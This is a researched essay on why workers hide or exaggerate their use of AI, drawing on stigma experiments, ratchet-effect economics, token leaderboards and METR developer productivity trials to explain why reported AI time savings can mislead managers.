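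A good reputation might also protect a worker. The evaluators in Reif and colleagues' experiments judged strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty could be weaker for someone with a long record of hard work. Almog tried to imitate such a record by telling half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible that the HR specialist knew all the candidates had done well on Upwork before. These workers avoided the AI just as much as the rest. Some said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. But the reassurance covered every candidate, so it gave nobody an advantage over the others competing for the second job. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a manager would judge an employee they had known for years.

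### Hiding AI and doing without it

Workers in Almog's experiment could not hide their AI use from the specialist, so they could look less reliant on AI only by using it less. The experiment is therefore evidence that people avoid AI, not that they conceal their use of it. Company records in the code study also suggest avoidance. After a year, only 41% of almost 28,700 engineers had tried the AI tool (43% of the men and 31% of the women), although the company's own tests had found that it made developers up to 30% more productive.

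Fear of judgment explains part of this gap. Gai, Hou and Tu asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Among those who expected little or no penalty, 61% used the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Hujber, in *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence*, reports that this expectation explained the gaps between groups better than factors such as the effort of learning the tool. But the average answer was below 2 on a seven-point scale for both men and women. Most engineers weren't very worried, so the fear can't be the main reason more than half the company never tried the tool.

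Some of those engineers may have been hiding their AI use rather than avoiding AI. The records covered only the company's own tool, so an engineer could have used an outside chatbot instead. Gai expects that if an employer forces people to report their AI use, some will stop using it and others will lie about how much they use it.

There is less direct evidence that stigma causes concealment. Participants in the first experiment by Reif and colleagues said they would be less likely to disclose AI use, but they were only imagining the situation. None of these experiments followed employees who actually hid AI use from a manager. The surveys show that many workers don't disclose their AI use, but not how many would disclose it if the penalty disappeared.

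Whether researchers hide their AI use or avoid AI matters to anyone measuring its effect. Suppose the researcher who runs a weekly evaluation works on a team that looks down on AI, and always reports ten hours for the job. If she secretly uses an agent and the job really takes two hours, her manager underestimates what AI is already doing. If she avoids the agent and the job does take ten hours, her manager is right about the present but may underestimate how quickly things could change.

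Suppose the team comes to accept AI. Her reported time falls from ten hours to two whether she had been avoiding the agent or hiding it. She works faster than before only if she had been avoiding it; otherwise, only her reports have changed. A manager who relies on those reports could not tell which had happened. Usage logs would show whether she had been running the agent all along, but as Almog's experiment suggests, a worker who knows that her manager reads the logs may use the agent less.

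None of this evidence comes from AI labs, where the penalty is probably smaller. Lab researchers work on AI, and most of their managers presumably use it. Molly Sands, who heads the Atlassian group behind the 2026 experiment, says that in the tech industry the people who don't use AI are the ones who have to explain themselves. But labs also hire researchers for their judgment, which is what the workers in Almog's study were anxious to defend. A researcher might readily say that an agent ran her tests but hesitate to say that it also chose them and wrote her conclusions. If so, a lab would know much more about how much routine work it had automated than about how often AI was making the research decisions.

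## Fear of higher targets and job loss

A worker whose colleagues all approve of AI may still lose out by telling her manager how much time it saves. If a ten-hour job now takes two hours, the manager may fill the other eight with new work, or decide that the team needs fewer people. Economists studied the threat of extra work long before AI and call it the ratchet effect. People hold back because good performance today leads to a harder target tomorrow.

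### Holding back in a machine shop

The sociologist Donald Roy observed the ratchet effect during a little under eleven months in an American machine shop, and published his best-known findings in 1952. According to a summary by Roger Martin, quoted in the blog post *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (2012), engineers in a timing department gave each job a point value based on its difficulty. Operators earned one cent per point, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour.

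On easy jobs, the operators could have scored far more than they did. But they knew that if anyone passed about 134 points an hour, the timing department would lower the job's point value, often dramatically. They worked slowly or loafed for hours to stay under that limit, and 47% of all hours fell between 115 and 134 points. When Roy turned in 150 points on an easy job, angry coworkers confronted him.

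They had a financial reason to be angry. At 150 points, Roy earned 16 cents an hour more than at 134. If the timing department had then cut the job's value by a quarter, the same effort would have earned him about 112 points, or 22 cents an hour less than he could safely have made before. Every other operator who was assigned that job would have taken the same cut.

Experiments by the economists Cardella and Depew suggest that such contact between workers matters. They found very little ratchet effect when they evaluated a group's combined output, which they attributed to free-riding, since each worker could leave the holding back to others. The effect returned when workers could talk to each other. Pendleton and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that workplace sociology explains workers' responses to pay better than behavioral economics does, because it takes account of social structure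 and context. Roy's shop fits that view. The pay rules explain why 134 was a sensible limit, but Roy learned it from the men around him and was holding back as they did within a month.

The ratchet effect, or fear of a lower rate, explains only part of the slack in the shop. In another 24% of hours, operators produced between 35 and 54 points, on jobs so hard for their point value that they gave up on beating the guaranteed wage and did just enough to avoid being fired. Roy estimated that these two kinds of holding back together kept the shop to about half of its potential output.

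Roy's figures also come from a single workshop. In the introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a French collection of Roy's papers, Jean-Michel Chapoulie writes that nobody has seriously disputed the results, but almost everyone who cites them ignores the unusual historical setting. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Burawoy compared Roy's experience of the factory with his own thirty years later, and traced changes in factory life to the plant's markets and to wider shifts in industrial relations. Roy's proportions are therefore a poor guide to a modern office, but the reason for holding back could apply wherever a manager bases next year's workload on this year's.

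New technology makes the problem worse. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes a firm that installs new equipment when neither it nor its workers know how fast the work should go. The firm would like to adjust its standard as it learns, but workers who expect this have a reason to go slowly at first. Timing the work helps only partly, because people get faster with experience, current workers have a reason to make the job look slow while being timed, and an outsider would need training before the timing was meaningful. A manager trying to find out how long a report should take with AI faces all of these difficulties, and the tools may change before she has an answer.

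### Why a manager who can't promise learns less

Much of the theory comes from the study of state-planned economies, where factories had annual targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modeled how much a factory produces when producing more earns a reward now but leads to harder targets later.

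A simple rule shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a factory earns a bonus for each unit above its target, and each year the planner moves the target a fraction *a* of the way from its old level toward what the factory actually produced. One extra unit this year earns one bonus. It also raises next year's target by *a*, the following year's by *a*(1 − *a*), and so on, and each increase costs the factory part of a later bonus. If the factory discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, those losses add up to *a*/(*r* + *a*) of a bonus in today's money, which leaves

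1 − *a*/(*r* + *a*) = *r*/(*r* + *a*)

With *a* at 0.5 and *r* at 10%, an advertised bonus of one dollar for an extra unit of output is really worth only 17 cents.

In that example, the factory at least knows the rule. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983; journal version 1985) objected that planners usually don't commit to any rule. In their model, a factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only the factory knows which. The planner sets a pay scheme, watches what the factory produces, and uses what it has learned to set a new scheme.

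Suppose the factory can fill an order for $60 if it is efficient and $90 if it is not. A planner who can't tell which, and who needs the order filled either way, has to pay $90, so an efficient factory keeps $30. If the factory reveals its efficiency in the first year, the planner will pay only $60 in the second, and the factory loses that $30. An efficient factory will therefore imitate an inefficient one unless the planner offers it roughly $30 extra in the first year. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner may end up paying for the information or going without it, and that a planner who wants the truth may have to offer a scheme that would be too generous if there were no second year.

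If a planner could credibly promise to keep paying $90, the factory would have no reason to hide its true cost. But once the planner knows that cost, breaking the promise saves $30. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that such promises are often missing inside organizations too, because contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency. This leaves somebody with discretion, which they can use to exploit what others have revealed. A manager may sincerely tell her team that faster work won't mean more work, and then lose a budget fight or leave for another job. Freixas and colleagues expected some form of the ratchet effect in any long relationship of this kind, including delegation within a firm. The effect could therefore also discourage a team's head from telling the company's leadership how many hours the team has saved.

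Competition for workers can weaken the effect. In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), people held back substantially without competition and hardly at all with it, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. If the result carries over to AI labs, a researcher whom several labs want to hire has less to fear from higher targets than a payroll clerk with one local employer. But that is an inference from a laboratory game about pay and output, whose participants were not reporting what AI had done for them.

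### What a worker would need in return

The same reasoning gives a rough condition for disclosure. Suppose a worker has found a way to save *s* hours a week, and each of those hours is worth *w* to her. If she tells her manager, he will take back a share *k* of the hours by raising her targets, which costs her *k·w·s* a week. *D* is the number of weeks this goes on for, reduced somewhat because people care less about later losses. Telling him also raises her chance of losing her job by *p*, and losing it would cost her *L*. She gains by speaking up only if the reward *b*, which includes any raise, bonus or better assignment, satisfies

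*b* > *k·w·s·D* + *p·L*

A hypothetical worker saves ten hours a week and values an hour at $50. If she speaks up, she expects her manager to take back half of the saving for the equivalent of 45 weeks. She also thinks speaking up would raise her chance of losing her job by two percentage points, and losing it would cost her $60,000. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates from data.

0.5 × $50 × 10 × 45 + 0.02 × $60,000 = $11,250 + $1,200 = $12,450

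She would need more than $12,450, or about six weeks' pay at $50 an hour. Higher targets account for 90% of that, so with these numbers the ratchet effect matters far more than the fear of dismissal. Changing a single input can shift that balance a lot.

| Change to the example | Cost of higher targets | Cost of job risk | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11,250 | $1,200 | $12,450 |
| Manager takes back every saved hour | $22,500 | $1,200 | $23,700 |
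| Saving is one hour a week | $1,125 | $1,200 | $2,325 |
| Manager would find out anyway after 12 weeks | $3,000 | $1,200 | $4,200 |
| Added chance of job loss is 20% | $11,250 | $12,000 | $23,250 |

The job risk overtakes the higher targets once *p* passes about 19%. According to Hartley and colleagues, the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. But *p* covers only the risk that disclosure adds, and most of that 20% presumably doesn't depend on what the worker tells anyone. For someone like Etherable, the programmer who had automated almost an entire job and expected to be fired for admitting it, *p* might be close to 100%. Higher targets would then hardly matter, because there would be no job left to have targets in. (The formula ignores this overlap and so slightly overstates the total. In the basic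 example, the error is $225.)

The formula leaves out the damage to a worker's reputation from admitting AI use, which would raise the required reward, and the risk of getting caught hiding it, which would lower the required reward. It also assumes the worker knows *k* and *p*, when in practice she is guessing what her manager will do, and she may guess high if she has just seen a round of layoffs.

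The bargain looks unpromising for the employer too. In the basic example, it would lose money by paying $12,450 to get back five hours a week, because those hours are worth only $11,250 over the period if it also values an hour at $50. Paying for disclosure makes sense only if the employer gains something beyond this worker's time, for instance by teaching her method to nine colleagues or by running it without her. But she has more reason to fear for her job if the method works easily without her.

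### When the method can replace its owner

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested how people react when they learn that records of their work can train AI to do it. They recruited 1,039 employed US workers through Prolific and randomly assigned each to watch one of two animated videos, both about two minutes long. Both videos explained that AI can handle tasks such as customer calls, expense reports and slide decks, but only one added that AI learns to do this from recordings of people at work.

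Workers who saw the explanation were less willing to document their work in detail, record a demonstration of their skills or accept more monitoring. An index of their unwillingness to do these things or to share private work-related messages and AI prompts rose by 35%. Cullen and colleagues also asked how people would behave if their employer were monitoring them. An index of responses such as working more slowly or avoiding company systems rose by 19%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

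These answers all describe intentions, so Cullen and colleagues also tested behavior. Everyone in their study earned money by answering surveys, which AI can also learn to do. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the results in the March 2026 version of the paper, which had 971 participants. Of those who watched the video about AI training, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. Those who watched it were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

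This is better evidence than a stated intention because refusing cost people money. The size of the effect is less certain. In the 2025 draft, a similar question about sharing survey answers produced a drop of only about 3%, which was barely significant. This is possibly because the later video mentioned the participants' own survey responses, while the earlier one used examples from other kinds of work. People may react much more strongly once they see that the records are theirs.

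The participants were protecting their expertise rather than hiding their use of AI, but the two can be hard to separate. In the 2025 sample, 60% said their AI prompts on non-work accounts contained information relevant to their jobs. If a worker shows her manager the prompts that get a chatbot to write her weekly report, she reveals both that she has automated the report and how to produce it without her. Among people who had job-relevant prompts or private messages, those who saw the explanation were about 6% less willing to share any of them, a much smaller change than in the overall index.

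Cullen and colleagues explain the withholding with a two-period model much like the one for planned factories. What a worker reveals in the first period helps train an AI system, and the firm can fall back on that system in the second period if it can't agree on a wage with her. A worker who foresees this holds back. The firm gets less work in the first period and a worse AI system in the second, and in some cases it would do better to promise never to train AI on its workers' data.

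Withholding knowledge works poorly for a worker whose colleagues know the same things. If ten clerks know the same shortcut, the firm needs to learn it from only one of them. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues argue against giving workers the right to sell their own work data, the remedy workers liked best. About 70% of those they asked wanted this right, but each sale would weaken the bargaining position of everyone else with similar knowledge. In the model, workers do better if they own the data collectively and bargain over it together.

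### Keeping methods from colleagues

Some workers have reason to hide their methods from colleagues as well as from managers. Michelle (2026) reports in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that workers are withholding expertise from colleagues because they fear that companies could use it to train AI. Cawley (2026) claims in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* that workers keep their prompting methods to themselves to protect their advantage.

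When an employer compares workers with each other, a worker who shares a useful technique gives up an advantage. Suppose two analysts have equal chances of winning a promotion worth $20,000, and one finds a set of prompts that raises her chance to 80%. If she shares the prompts, her chance falls back to 50%, so she loses $6,000 in expected value and gets only thanks in return. Competition may be increasing, as Tilo (2026), in *AI skills race driving coworker competition, report finds*, reports that workers are comparing how fast they take up AI. Layoffs could give workers even more reason to protect an advantage. In a ResumeBuilder survey of 1,000 full-time US employees, cited by Caldwell (2026) in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, 60.7% of workers who were anxious about layoffs had used AI to take over tasks that used to belong to a coworker.

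A hoarder's behavior looks different from that of a worker who fears higher targets. Roy's operators kept their output down and shared the secret with all their colleagues. A hoarder hides only the method and wants the manager to see as much output as possible, so the manager can see the gain but may attribute it to talent. The firm also loses most of the possible gain. If one person in a team of ten does 1.2 times as much work as before and the other nine don't change, the team does 1.02 times as much. If she shared a method that worked equally well for everyone, the team would do 1.2 times as much.

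Most surveys have not separated hoarding from other kinds of silence. Atlassian, for example, asked about openness with managers and peers together, so workers who are open with their managers but not their peers would be hard to identify from the answers.

### What workers say about their motives

Relatively few people cite job loss as a reason for keeping quiet about AI. In the Slingshot survey that BetaNews covered, younger workers mainly feared being judged, while older ones mainly saw no need to speak up. Paula Pinzon, who audits companies' management of AI, told Caldwell that the main driver she sees is "not fear of punishment but protection of perceived competence." Caldwell also cites a TalentLMS survey of employees who had kept quiet about not knowing how to do something. About half had not wanted to look incompetent, and 29% had not felt safe admitting it.

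Other evidence suggests that workers hide their AI use because they fear losing their jobs. In the ResumeBuilder survey, 62.8% of workers who were anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, and the share was 74.3% at companies that had already laid people off. Cawley's *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, from November 2026, attributes younger workers' secrecy to an attempt to keep their jobs, whereas the Slingshot survey attributed it to fear of being judged. The layoff figures have another possible explanation, though. People who keep their jobs after layoffs often take over a departed colleague's work, and their managers may be too busy to ask how they are coping with it.

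The motives that surveys list separately also overlap. A worker may fear looking incompetent mainly because managers who cut staff start with the people they think least of. If she ticks "being judged," the survey records a worry about image, although a secure job might be enough to make her disclose her AI use. Social desirability bias could also hide fear, since "I didn't see the need" is more comfortable to say than "I was afraid." In one case, a manager praised a team for work that AI had helped to prepare. The team lead told the psychologist Cassidy Blair that the AI use had stayed secret because the final output belonged to the team and not the tool. That may have been the whole reason, but telling the manager would also have put the praise at risk.

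People may not know why they do it, either. After a few years in Roy's shop, an operator could have stopped at 134 points out of habit, or to avoid an argument with his colleagues, without thinking of the timing department. If asked why, he might honestly have said that everyone worked this way. The custom would still have existed because operators feared a rate cut.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by changing what people have to fear and observing what they do. Cullen and colleagues ran one on expertise and found that a two-minute video about AI training made some people turn down money. An equivalent test for hidden automation would give randomly chosen workers a credible promise about their jobs and workloads, then compare the time savings they reported with those reported by other workers.

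Even if the answers were accurate, a motive that few people name could account for most of the hidden time. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers who hide their AI use, 90 save half an hour a week and see no reason to mention it. The other ten have automated 15 hours a week and fear losing their jobs. Only those ten would name that fear in a survey, but they would account for 150 of the 195 hours hidden each week, or 77%.

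## Why some workers and managers overstate AI use

Overstating AI use means claiming more use, or more benefit from it, than there is. A worker who fears losing her job has a reason to do this if she thinks her employer will keep the people who use AI most. The same fear may lead other workers to hide how much AI does for them.

In November, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees feel pushed to use AI even when it slows them down, and that they lie about how much it has helped. Such slowdowns seem common. In the WalkMe survey that Lichtenberg covered, half of workers said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand.

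Estimates of how common overstatement is vary with the survey question. The highest figures are for knowledge and skills. Pluralsight, which sells technology training, found in 2025 that 79% of professionals and 91% of top executives exaggerated their AI knowledge, according to EMARKETER's *The great AI bluff*. In GCheck's *Automation Anxiety Report* (2026), 63% of 1,500 US workers had lied about or exaggerated their AI skills. McEachran's *Faking it* (2026) reports that when the workforce analytics firm Visier asked 1,000 US workers about usage and expertise together, 48% admitted exaggerating. The lowest figure is for pretending to use AI at all. The recruitment firm Howdy.com found that 16% of 1,047 professionals did this, according to eWeek's *AI at Work*.

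Howdy's figure is the most relevant to how much work AI is doing, because someone who bluffs about AI in a job interview may still report their daily use honestly.

According to Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, employees are more likely to exaggerate when their employer has made AI mandatory or when they feel judged on how they use it (reported in McEachran). Claiming to save time is riskier than claiming to use AI. A worker who says that AI saves her ten hours a week may be given ten more hours of work, and if she invented the saving, she will have to do the extra work outside her normal hours. Saying that she has an agent open all day carries no such risk. Workers therefore probably exaggerate their AI use to managers more than they exaggerate their time savings, though none of these surveys compared the two.

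Nobody sets targets based on survey answers, so respondents can make large claims without consequence. The writer Cal Newport discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers who said AI saved them an average of 11 hours a week, although only 13% saw any improvement in their company's performance. One explanation he passes on is "workplace theater," or making a show of working for bosses and colleagues. Another is honest miscounting, such as forgetting the time spent waiting for an agent to finish.

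### Ranking staff by tokens

Usage logs don't depend on what people say, but employees can still inflate them. In 2026, employees at two large technology companies did so by running up their use of tokens, the small units of text or data that AI models process. This practice became known as "tokenmaxxing."

Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that one employee created the Meta leaderboard, "Claudeonomics," as their own project. It covered more than 85,000 staff, who used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* puts the top user at 281 billion, about 400 times the average if that figure covers the same 30 days. High-ranking users received titles such as "Token Legend," and some employees left agents running for hours just to raise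 their numbers.

The dashboard came down after The Information wrote about it. But according to Fortune (2026), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly endorsed the thinking behind it and said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens. An employee who heard that might well conclude that a high token count would help their career.

Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews. Several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. As with a promise not to raise targets, employees can't be sure that managers will keep their word.

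Amazon later closed its leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected Amazon closed it because the ranking was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating to raise their rank, including one who did so after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's explanation and the employees' suspicions could both be right, since a ranking can increase AI use even if the added use isn't useful.

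Logs accurately record the tokens used by an agent left running overnight, but token use doesn't measure work done. Suppose the researcher's agent uses 20 million tokens on her weekly evaluation and saves her eight hours, while a colleague's agent uses 200 million tokens rewriting one file over the weekend and saves no time. The colleague would rank far ahead in the log. Fortune cites Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

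Meta and Amazon both develop advanced AI models, which makes these cases more relevant to AI labs than most of the evidence on hidden automation. But Meta's leaderboard covered the whole company, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in particular. A lab that judged its research speed by token spending could still make the same error.

In July, Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, described tokenmaxxing as a brief era that had delivered the opposite of what it promised. That month, Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reported that Scott Wu, whose company makes AI coding agents, wanted employers to measure output instead of token use. But one executive told Lichtenberg that token spending had grown from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and that the company didn't want people to stop.

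### Managers who pretend AI is working

Managers also exaggerate, and their claims can cover a whole team. Starting in spring 2025, the sociologist Diana Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers about automation. In *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, Enriquez (2026) found that they often humored executives who wanted to hear that AI was working. They would produce an error-free draft and say that AI had written it, when the tool had failed to produce even one coherent version. This is the reverse of the more familiar practice of passing off AI's work as one's own. With jobs scarce, the managers felt they had to look enthusiastic, and some felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI. Enriquez doesn't say how many of the 50 had faked a success.

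Executives rate their organizations' use of AI more highly than workers do. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) describes a survey of 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers by Asana, which makes work-management software. Executives scored their organizations 75.2 out of 100 for how well they use AI, while workers scored them 58.2. The gap was 11.6 points in organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones. This pattern would fit reports becoming more flattering at each layer of management, but executives and workers may also be judging different things.

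Of the executives surveyed, 61% said that leadership had full visibility into daily AI use, compared with 36% of workers. Yet 72% of executives said that employees used unapproved tools. If every executive answered both questions, at least 33% said both things, which are compatible only if leaders can also see the use of unapproved tools.

In a two-year study of a large telecoms company, account managers said they were using a new sales method but mostly carried on as before. Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and Huysman published the study in the journal *Organization Science*, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) summarizes it. The company had about 100 account managers, who sold to other businesses and knew their customers from years of lunches and sporting events. Under the new method, data scientists introduced algorithms that used historical data to identify sales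 opportunities.

Pachidi and co-authors call this "symbolic conformity." It usually protects workers, who can keep their habits while they wait for a fad to pass. But here the data scientists wanted the project to succeed, so they hid how little the account managers used the algorithms and declared the new approach a great success. Management adopted it fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

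The account managers and the data scientists each had their own reason to say that the method was in use, so their agreement was poor evidence, though it presumably made both groups' claims more convincing. Management also had no real evidence that the algorithms sold more than the lunches did. Any one account manager would have found it hard to be honest, because they would have looked like the only laggard among 100 people.

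This case comes from a single company, whose algorithms were much simpler than today's AI agents. The company might also have cut the account managers if they had been honest. Still, the case shows that overstatement can lead workers to lose the jobs they were trying to protect. It also suggests a risk for AI labs, though this is an inference from a sales department. A lab that wrongly believed its agents had taken over safety evaluations might reassign the people still doing them.

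### Why the errors don't cancel

If some workers hide their AI use and others exaggerate it, a manager might hope that the total comes out about right. It can, but only by luck. Let *T* be the share of workers who really use AI, *c* the share of those users who conceal it, and *o* the share of non-users who falsely claim to use it. The share who report using AI is then

*T*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *T*)*o*

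The first part counts honest users and the second counts pretenders. Very different offices can produce the same answer:

| | Office where people hide AI | Office where people show off AI |
|---|---|---|
| True use (*T*) | 60% | 25% |
| Users who conceal it (*c*) | 40% | 0% |
| Non-users who claim it (*o*) | 10% | 20% |
| Honest users | 36% | 25% |
| Pretenders | 4% | 15% |
| Reported use | 40% | 40% |

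A manager who hears "40%" can't tell which office she runs. If she calls the reported share *R* and knows both error rates, she can work backward:

*T* = (*R* − *o*) / (1 − *c* − *o*)

But the surveys don't supply those rates. Howdy's 16%, for instance, is a share of all the professionals it surveyed, whereas *o* is a share of non-users only.

The errors cancel only when the number of concealers equals the number of pretenders. In the office where people hide AI, 24 workers in every 100 conceal their use and only 40 don't use AI, so 60% of those non-users would have to claim falsely that they do. As AI use spreads, fewer people are left who could pretend. If 95% of a company's staff use AI and a fifth of them hide it, reported use will be at most 81%, even if every non-user claims to be a user. At AI labs, where presumably almost everyone uses AI, people who overstate their use would therefore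 mostly be exaggerating how much AI helps.

Changes in reported AI use over time are no more reliable. Suppose half of a company's workers use AI throughout a year in which the company goes from discouraging AI use to rewarding it. At the start, 40% of users hide their use and no non-users claim to use AI, so reported use is 30%. By the end, no users hide their use and 30% of non-users falsely claim to use AI, so reported use has more than doubled to 65%, although actual use is still 50%.

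The total hours a team reports saving can be correct and still mislead its manager. If the researcher hides the eight hours she saves each week and a colleague who saves nothing claims eight, the total is right, but the manager may send everyone to learn the colleague's methods. The manager may also arrange extra checks on work the colleague did by hand, while nobody checks the agent's evaluations.

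### When to expect each error

Workers have more reason to hide their AI use when their colleagues look down on it, when AI could replace them, or when the time it saves turns into extra work. The worry about extra work is realistic, since over half of the workers in the WalkMe survey said that because of AI, their manager or team now wanted more work from them in the same hours, according to CIO Dive.

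People are more likely to exaggerate their AI use when their employer rewards visible use and doesn't check their claims. In GCheck's survey, 64% of workers said that no employer had verified their AI skills, and 29% said they would present themselves more honestly if employers made clear what would be independently verified. Even if all of those 29% were among the 63% who had exaggerated, they would make up less than half of that group.

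Fear of losing her job can lead a worker to hide or overstate her AI use, depending on whom she expects the company to cut. If she expects it to cut people whose work AI can do, she has a reason to hide her automation. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* describes a different fear, that the threat comes from colleagues who use AI rather than from the tools. A worker who believes this has a reason to appear to use AI too.

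Many workplaces give people reasons both to overstate their AI use and to hide it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. Tangermann says this penalty appears even in workplaces that encourage AI. An employee in such a workplace might want executives to see her as a heavy AI user but not want her supervisor to know she used AI for a report.

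GCheck's survey suggests that many people both exaggerate their AI skills and resist AI use at work. Of those surveyed, 63% had exaggerated their skills and 81% had done at least one thing to discourage or limit AI use at work, so at least 44% must have done both.

The same person may also exaggerate one use of AI and hide another. Suppose the researcher's company encourages everyone to draft emails with AI. This saves her one hour a week, but she tells her manager it saves three. She doesn't mention the eight hours she saves on the evaluation, because that is the work she was hired to do. Her manager hears about three saved hours instead of nine, and concludes that AI is good for email but hasn't yet made much difference to research.

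## Why time saved may not show up as faster research

Even if the manager learns about all nine hours a week that the researcher thinks AI saves her, the team may not reach its results any sooner. Her estimate may be wrong. She may also take the saved hours as free time or spend them on extra work of little value. Or she may finish her part early and then wait for a reviewer or for computing power.

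A short formula gives the speedup when none of this happens. Let *f* be the share of the work in a research cycle that AI can help with, and let *a* be how many times faster AI makes that share. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Imagine a research cycle, from the first idea to a finished result, that takes 100 hours of work, one step after another. If AI makes 40 of those hours five times faster, they shrink to 8. The other 60 don't change, so the cycle takes 68 hours:

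1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 100/68 = 1.47

Even an AI that did its share instantly would leave 60 hours of other work, for a speedup of 1.67.

The 1.47 also assumes that people put all 32 saved hours back into the research. If they keep a share *h* of the time saved, the speedup is

1 / (1 − (1 − *h*)·*f*·(1 − 1/*a*))

If researchers keep half the time they save, the cycle takes 84 hours and the speedup falls to 1.19. A company that timed only its finished results would measure this speedup but could not tell that 1.47 was possible with its AI.

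### Savings that people misjudge

Some apparent time savings aren't real. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

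For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed about 80, but they had actually needed 119. Outside experts in economics had predicted 61 minutes, and those in machine learning 62.

The measured result comes from the hours the programmers logged for each task, so they weren't bad at keeping time. But none of them could see how long the same task would have taken the other way, with or without AI. The coin flip supplied that comparison, which the researcher who never timed her old ten-hour evaluation doesn't have.

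The trial is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' work. The models were much weaker than today's, the sample was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, because it shows that skilled people can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down. METR knows of no other study that compares self-reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

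METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept working without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

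Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured cut is only 5%.

This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or large open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more. METR thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, and that developers had become faster with it by early 2026. It also found that people who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task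 took, because they worked on something else while they waited. A lab that ran the same experiment on its own researchers would probably have all of these problems, since its staff are presumably even less willing to give up their agents.

### Savings that people keep

Most workers report fairly small savings. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. European workers who use AI report a median saving of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), which covers research by the European Central Bank. Even someone who saves three hours in a 40-hour week and spends them all on more work gets only about 8% more done, which an employer could easily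 miss.

Some workers keep the time they save for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. But workers who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of work time that users spent on breaks and idleness rose by 1.3 percentage points.

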